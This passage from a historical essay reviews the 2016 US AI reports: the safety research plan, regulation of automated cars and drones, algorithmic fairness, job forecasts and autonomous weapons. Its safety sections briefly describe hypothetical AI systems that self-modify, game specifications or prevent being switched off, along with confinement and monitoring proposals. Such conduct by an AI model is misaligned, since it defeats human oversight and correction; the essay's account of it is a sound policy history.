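The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) treated long-term safety as a technical subject. Smith was less closely involved with this plan than with the October report. In June 2016, the AI subcommittee, which Felten co-chaired, requested the plan from the council's subcommittee on Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD), which coordinates federal computing research. NITRD set up a task force under Lynne Parker, a division director at the National Science Foundation, and Jason Matheny, director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the intelligence agencies.

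The National Science and Technology Council published the plan's letter, dated 13 October 2016, under the names of Bryan Biegel and James Kurose, NITRD's co-chairs. Smith did not sign it. Biegel and Kurose explained that the plan set priorities but did not define research agendas for individual agencies, which would continue to follow their own missions and budgets.

Strategy 4 of the plan concerned safety and security. The task force gave four sources of danger, for which it cited a 2015 presentation on the Defense Department's work on autonomy:

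- **Complex and uncertain environments.** A system may face more situations than anyone can test, including some that its designers never considered.
- **Emergent behaviour.** If a system keeps learning after its release, its behaviour may depend on periods when nobody was supervising it.
- **Goal misspecification.** Human goals are hard to translate into computer instructions, so the programmed goal may differ from the intended one.
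- **Human-machine interactions.** People respond to a system in different ways, and their responses can affect whether it is safe.

Goal misspecification, the problem Soares and Russell had described, appears here as an ordinary engineering hazard, with no mention of superintelligence. The task force called for research on systems that can explain their results, on verification, and on attacks such as contaminating a system's training data.

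Strategy 4 ends with a paragraph on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". The task force wrote that AI systems may eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", making substantial changes to their own software without human programmers. It wanted four kinds of research to keep such systems safe. Self-monitoring architectures would check that a system's behaviour still matched its designers' original goals. Confinement strategies would prevent a system's release while people were evaluating it. Value learning would let a system infer what its users want. Value frameworks that are "provably resistant to self-modification" would prevent a system from rewriting its own values along with its code.

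This went further than the October report's safety pages, which had left out value learning. The task force also cited a survey of responses to catastrophic risk from artificial general intelligence. Matheny had published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction in 2007, so he may have contributed, but the plan does not identify who drafted the paragraph. The paragraph's main weakness is that it ties alignment to self-modification. A system can pursue the wrong goal without modifying itself, as the plan's own list of dangers shows. The paragraph also included no budget or responsible agency.

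The first Trump administration kept the paragraph word for word in its 2019 update. The update reprinted much of the 2016 text and added new passages, so keeping the paragraph was not necessarily a fresh endorsement. One addition to Strategy 4 reported that technical solutions to known safety and security problems "remain elusive". Another called for methods of evaluating and containing AI that would keep pace with its capabilities.

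OSTP asked for comments again in 2022. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2022) supported all eight of the plan's aims and proposed changes to seven. In the 2023 update, the National Science and Technology Council dropped the old paragraph and wrote that long-term risks include "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence". It also named specification gaming, in which a system learns to meet numerical targets without doing the intended task. The council said these risks were hard to quantify and needed more research. The new text describes the danger more openly than the old one but is less useful to a researcher, because it omits the four lines of work on self-modifying systems.

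The second Trump administration set out to replace the 2023 version. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation asked, in its *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* (2025), how the government could rewrite "the previous administration's" plan. According to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*, comments closed on 29 May and the new plan would cover the next three to five years. In July the administration also promised a new research plan in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). In August 2026 OSTP had yet to deliver an AI plan, according to The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list*. That plan may be the one meant to replace the 2023 version, in which case the 2023 wording on existential risk had not yet been replaced.

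### Reactions in 2016

MIRI called the October report "very promising", pointing to its acknowledgement of the debate on AI risk and its recommendation to invest in research on longer-term capabilities. MIRI also noted that the report cited a MIRI paper reviewing 95 predictions about the arrival of AI. This was a generous reading, since the report concluded that such concerns should hardly affect policy, but official recognition of the subject was new. Robohub was less impressed, writing in *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) that the White House had "punted" most of the bigger questions to future legislators.

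The report's middle position was open to criticism from both sides, as comments sent to OSTP that summer show. Manuel Beltran of Boeing thought General AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences" and wanted long-term work on its ethics. Sven Koenig, writing for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, complained that the media featured "celebrity non-experts". He thought superintelligence was decades away and might never come, and he warned that exaggerated belief in AI's abilities would lead to disappointment, which could cause a backlash against research. The committee's view of the timing was close to Koenig's, but it accepted the case for studying long-term problems.

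The October report also cited "Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030", which Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) had published in September. The AI100 panel, whose members included Etzioni, found no reason to think AI was an imminent threat to humankind. Nobody had built machines with long-term goals and intentions of their own, and the panel thought it unlikely that anyone would in the near future. Its report offers little guidance on what might happen after 2030, the last year it considered.

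President Obama took a similar view in a conversation with Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab, which WIRED published in October 2016. According to MIRI's account, he considered General AI "a reasonably long way away" and had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. But he saw "some prudence" in looking for benchmarks that would show that general intelligence was approaching. If it took three or five decades to arrive, he said, later generations would "see it coming and figure it out".

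Ito thought General AI would need a dozen or two breakthroughs, which people could monitor as they happened. Obama joked that somebody should stay close to the power cord. Cutting the power works only if the system has not acted to prevent it. Bostrom's institute had asked OSTP for research on this problem, which it called interruptibility.

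## What the reports proposed on regulation, fairness, jobs and weapons

The National Science and Technology Council advised the government to start with the risks AI already posed, and spent much of the October report on them. For vehicles, public decisions and weapons, it mostly proposed building on existing rules. It left jobs to a separate report in December.

### Regulation

Cars, aircraft and many other products that use AI already had regulators in 2016, so the council asked what AI changed about each product. It said regulators should compare the risks AI removes with those it adds. If existing rules cover a risk, regulators should ask whether those rules are adequate or need adapting. Where a new requirement would raise costs or slow a useful invention, they should look for a cheaper way to protect safety and fair competition. Most respondents to OSTP's request for information had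 asked for something similar.

A regulator who looks only at the risk a product adds can block one that saves lives. An automated car, for example, may make mistakes that no person would make and still crash less often than human drivers. Judging this takes expertise, so Recommendation 5 called for senior technical experts in the agencies that regulate AI products, with enough "seats at the table". Smith made a similar case for putting technologists in policy meetings. Recommendation 6 encouraged staff exchanges, such as through a federal programme that lends people between agencies, universities and state governments.

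The council's case study was the Department of Transportation, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates cars and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. The council said experts agreed that automated cars would eventually be safer than human drivers and might prevent most of the tens of thousands of deaths on American roads each year. But human drivers already averaged only about one death per 100 million vehicle miles, and the council called matching that record "a formidable challenge".

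Driving is hard to automate partly because nobody can describe it concisely enough to turn the description straight into software. Obeying every traffic law is not enough, because a skilled driver will cross a double yellow line to avoid an accident. Such moments are rare, but a car that often mishandles them cannot match human drivers' safety record. Learning systems are more dependable in situations that resemble their training data, which is least likely to include rare situations.

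A company would need about 300 million miles of driving without a death to be 95 percent confident that its cars have a lower rate of fatal accidents than human drivers. If a fleet had exactly the human rate, its chance of covering *n* million miles without a death would be about *e*<sup>−*n*/100</sup>, which falls to 5 percent at roughly 300 million miles. One hundred test cars that each covered 100,000 miles a year would take 30 years to drive that far, and a major change to the software would arguably restart the count.

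Counting more frequent events, such as minor crashes and near misses, gives an answer sooner. Commercial airlines already shared such data, but the car industry had no comparable system. Recommendation 7 was that the Department of Transportation should work with industry and researchers to share more data. In June 2021 NHTSA went further and ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles.

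The FAA's first general rule for small commercial drones took effect on 29 August 2016 and covered aircraft under 55 pounds. Operators could fly only by day, no higher than 400 feet, within their own sight and never over people. The FAA planned to loosen these limits in stages as evidence accumulated, and in 2021 it began to allow some routine flights at night and over people. For the longer term, Recommendation 8 called for an automated air traffic system for both piloted and autonomous aircraft. The council doubted that the existing system, which relied on people talking to one another, could handle future traffic.

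The administration released a Federal Automated Vehicles Policy on 20 September 2016. It included a 15-point safety assessment for manufacturers and a model policy for states that separated their responsibilities from the federal government's. The Department of Transportation planned to update both regularly, and Recommendation 9 endorsed this gradual approach.

The evidence on safety is now much better. Waymo, whose driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week, analysed over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo did the analysis itself, but injury crashes are common enough for a meaningful comparison. Deaths are still too rare to compare, since at the national rate there would be only two or three over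 that distance.

Self-driving cars still have trouble with unusual situations. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered an area closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. Ten years earlier, the organisers in Pittsburgh had chosen a highway construction zone as their example of a hard case.

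Starting from existing rules works best when a product has an obvious regulator. A general-purpose model has none, since one company may sell it for programming, tutoring and medical advice. According to Transformer, three proposals in Congress in 2026, including the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department for the most advanced models.

### Fairness

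The White House had been studying discrimination by algorithms since a 2014 report on big data. In May 2016 it published another report, on big data and civil rights, which distinguished faults in an algorithm's input data from faults in how the algorithm works (Future of Privacy Forum, *White House Releases Report on Big Data and Discrimination*).

Credit scoring was one of its examples. A lender could use phone bills, education and social media connections to score someone with little credit history, according to Nextgov's *White House* (2016). This might open up credit to people whom lenders would otherwise refuse, but if an applicant's connections also had little contact with ordinary lending, the new data could reinforce the existing disparity in access to credit. In a blog post she co-wrote, Smith warned that algorithmic systems "are not infallible" because they depend on imperfect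 inputs and on the people who design them, according to GovInsider's *US report warns on big data discrimination*.

In the October report, the council explained that a system can discriminate even if its developers are unbiased. It used an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in which a model is trained to detect false names. The model may learn that a first name is more likely to be false if it appears only once in the data. This rule can work well overall, because people who make up a name often choose something fanciful. But members of a small ethnic group with its own naming traditions are also more likely to have a first name that appears only once, so the model is more likely to mistake their real names for false ones.

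The following numbers are invented to show the effect in a service with 10,000 accounts. The detector flags every first name that appears once.

| Type of account | Accounts | Flagged as false | Share classified wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real name, majority group | 9,000 | 90 | 1% |
| Real name, minority group | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| False name | 900 | 720 | 20% |

The detector classifies 96.9 percent of all accounts correctly, yet a member of the minority is 40 times as likely as a member of the majority to have a real name rejected. This happens because the minority is small, so its names are more often unique. It can happen even when the sample represents the population perfectly and nobody treats the minority's names differently. Hardt also pointed out that models usually become more accurate with more examples, so they may be more accurate for a large group than a small one.

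The stakes are higher when officials use AI systems. The council cited evidence from the news organisation ProPublica that a commercial tool used by some judges produced racially biased risk scores for defendants. In Recommendation 16, it urged federal agencies to take "extra care" to ensure, using evidence from testing, that systems behind consequential decisions about individuals are effective and fair. Recommendation 17 concerned federal grants for such systems to state and local governments, which run most courts and police forces. The council recommended that agencies review the grant terms to ensure that the systems would be sufficiently transparent and supported by evidence of efficacy and fairness.

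An examiner can get this evidence through black-box testing, which means giving a system made-up cases and observing the results. For the name detector, the examiner could submit accounts that differ only in the first name. But the council did not specify a measure of fairness. An agency that checked only total accuracy might approve the detector in the table, while one that compared error rates between groups would probably reject it. Cath, Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the ‘Good Society’*, found a similar gap, because the report called for unbiased data without settling who had the authority to declare a data set unbiased.

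Later administrations developed the idea behind Recommendation 16. Under President Biden, the White House's *Algorithmic Discrimination Protections* set out the nonbinding principle that people "should not face discrimination by algorithms" and called on developers and users of automated systems to take continuous measures against it. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets management rules for federal agencies, issued binding requirements for agencies' use of AI that affects people's rights or safety.

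The Trump administration replaced those requirements in April 2025 with memorandum M-25-21. It applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their likely impact, monitor them and offer people a way to appeal. An agency that does not comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. These rules supply the procedures that Recommendation 16 lacked. But the memorandum governs agencies' own use of AI, so it does little about state and city purchases, which Recommendation 17 covered.

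### Jobs

Smith and four other senior officials signed the December report, the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016). Staff from five White House offices produced it, so her signature again shows agreement more than authorship. The opening letter called machines with broad human-level intelligence "unlikely" within 20 years, whereas Holdren and Smith had written "very unlikely" in October. The signatories did not explain the change, which may have been only an edit.

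The report cited two very different estimates of the share of American jobs at risk over the next decade or two. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated 47 percent, after asking AI experts which occupations foreseeable technology could replace. Researchers at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimated 9 percent by looking at the separate tasks within each job. If software took over the driving of a school bus, the driver's job might be counted as lost under the first method, but it could be counted as changed under the second because the driver also looks after children. For comparison, shrinking and closing businesses eliminate about 6 percent of American jobs every three months, while other businesses create slightly more.

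The White House Council of Economic Advisers sorted Frey and Osborne's results by hourly pay. The figure was 83 percent for jobs that paid less than $20, 31 percent for those between $20 and $40, and 4 percent for those above $40. The report's text describes these as shares of jobs that would come under pressure, but its chart labels them as median probabilities of automation. A median probability of 83 percent means that half the jobs in the group have at least that risk, not that 83 percent of the jobs are at risk. On either reading, the danger falls mainly on low-paid workers. The OECD researchers found a similar pattern by education, with 44 percent of workers without a high school degree in highly automatable jobs, compared with 1 percent of those with at least a bachelor's degree.

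The economists also made their own estimate that automation might eliminate or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million of 3.7 million driving jobs. They based it on the share of each occupation they judged automated vehicles might replace, such as 80 to 100 percent for heavy truck drivers and 30 to 40 percent for school bus drivers. The total excludes any new jobs, and the economists warned that the changes might take years or decades.

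The first of the report's three strategies was to invest in AI, because American productivity growth had slowed from 2.5 percent a year in the decade after 1995 to 1.0 percent in the decade after 2005. The second was education and training, from early childhood to retraining for adults. The third was to help displaced workers and strengthen the position of workers generally, through better unemployment insurance, higher wages and new programmes such as wage insurance, which replaces part of the pay lost when someone has to take a lower-paid job.

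There was good evidence that displaced workers needed more help. Ten years or more after losing a job, they still earned at least 10 percent less than before. In 2014 the United States spent 0.1 percent of its national income on retraining, job-search help and similar programmes, while other OECD countries spent an average of 0.6 percent.

The White House team wrote that most of its proposals would be important "regardless of AI-driven automation". The October report had made a similar argument about superintelligence, but the argument is stronger here because better schools and unemployment insurance are useful even if the forecasts are wrong. But Cath and colleagues thought the proposals could have been better tailored to the problems AI creates.

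One part of the forecast now looks doubtful. The team thought that AI could not replicate creativity or human judgement, and it expected little decline in demand for highly skilled workers. Current models write software and prove mathematical theorems, which is highly paid work. Bundy (2017), in *Review of “Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence”*, had already noted in November 2016 that some people expected AI to affect professional jobs too. He also thought that AI would probably at first destroy many more jobs than it created, which could mean a period of mass unemployment.

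The federal government already had a wage insurance scheme for older workers who had lost their jobs to foreign trade, but it stopped admitting new groups of workers in July 2022, when the authority for the wider trade-assistance programme lapsed.

### Weapons

Recommendation 23 was for the government to "complete the development of a single, government-wide policy" on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The policy was to be consistent with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war.

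The National Science and Technology Council named two principles of international humanitarian law. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A missile that can distinguish an army truck from a school bus partly satisfies the principle of distinction. Proportionality is harder to automate. If the truck is next to a clinic, someone has to weigh the military value of destroying it against the likely harm to patients.

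The Defense Department already had its own rule, Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012. It applies to weapons that can select and engage targets with lethal force autonomously. Senior officials must review and approve such a weapon before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field it. The directive also requires rigorous testing and training, but it neither prohibits nor encourages these weapons. It binds only the Defense Department, whereas a government-wide policy would also cover agencies such as the CIA.

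Diplomats had been discussing lethal autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, without agreeing on what the term meant. Some governments counted remotely piloted drones as autonomous weapons, but the United States disagreed because a person controls a drone directly. Others focused on whether people kept "meaningful human control" over decisions about life and death, though the council noted that "meaningful human control" had no definition. The American priority was to insist that every weapon, autonomous or not, comply with existing law.

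This legal position limits what an attack may do but does not settle how much of the decision a person must make. Cath and colleagues found it unsatisfactory for a technology that raised so many unresolved ethical problems. A British House of Commons committee took the same position that October, but also suggested that the British government explain how people would stay involved in controlling such weapons.

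The Defense Department reissued its directive in January 2023 and kept the senior reviews, but the directive applies only to that department. It is unclear whether the government ever completed the government-wide policy proposed in Recommendation 23. Agencies were still discussing it in October 2016, and a finished version could be classified.

### How outsiders judged the approach

Cath and her co-authors compared the American documents with a draft on robotics that the European Parliament's legal affairs committee published on 31 May 2016, and with a report that the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published on 13 October, one day after the White House published its own.

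The European committee proposed a European agency for robotics and AI, which would advise governments and keep a register of smart robots. It also raised the possibility of compulsory insurance and of a new tax to make up for revenue lost to automation. But it left out AI that has no physical body, which excluded much of the software in the American report. The British committee favoured light regulation, as the White House did, and proposed a standing commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute to develop principles and encourage public debate.

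Cath and colleagues praised the Americans for their public consultation and for being the only ones with a detailed research plan. Their main complaint was that the White House relied too much on industry and had tried to fit "new round pegs into old square holes". They wanted governments to decide first what kind of society AI should serve, with advice from an independent international council. They also called the British commission an excellent suggestion, and disclosed that they worked at the institute that would host it.

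Their criticism of old rules is more convincing for some uses of AI than for others. Vehicle regulators already know how to investigate crashes and order recalls, which a new AI agency would have to learn. The case for a new agency is much stronger for systems that no existing agency oversees.

Two of the team later compared European and American policy in *Achieving a 'Good AI Society'* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021). A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes the 2016 reports and later American documents as mostly concerned with preserving the country's lead in AI while limiting regulatory overreach.

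Bundy was more forgiving. He thought the October report avoided some of the hardest questions and complained that it had "hived off" jobs and weapons, but he recommended it as a balanced review and wrote that answers to everything would be "too much to expect". His view is reasonable, because a new president took office about three months after the report came out. Three months is rarely enough time to propose a regulation, take public comments and finalize it, and a new administration can ignore its predecessor's advice. Cath and colleagues saw this danger early in 2017, when they found little attention to AI in the Trump administration and few resources to carry out the recommendations.

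The short time left helps explain the lack of finished rules, but it is a weaker explanation for the lack of detail. The council could still have proposed a measure of fairness for Recommendation 16 or set a deadline for the weapons policy. The Department of Transportation had started earlier, and by the time the October report came out, its drone rule was in force and it had published its vehicle policy.
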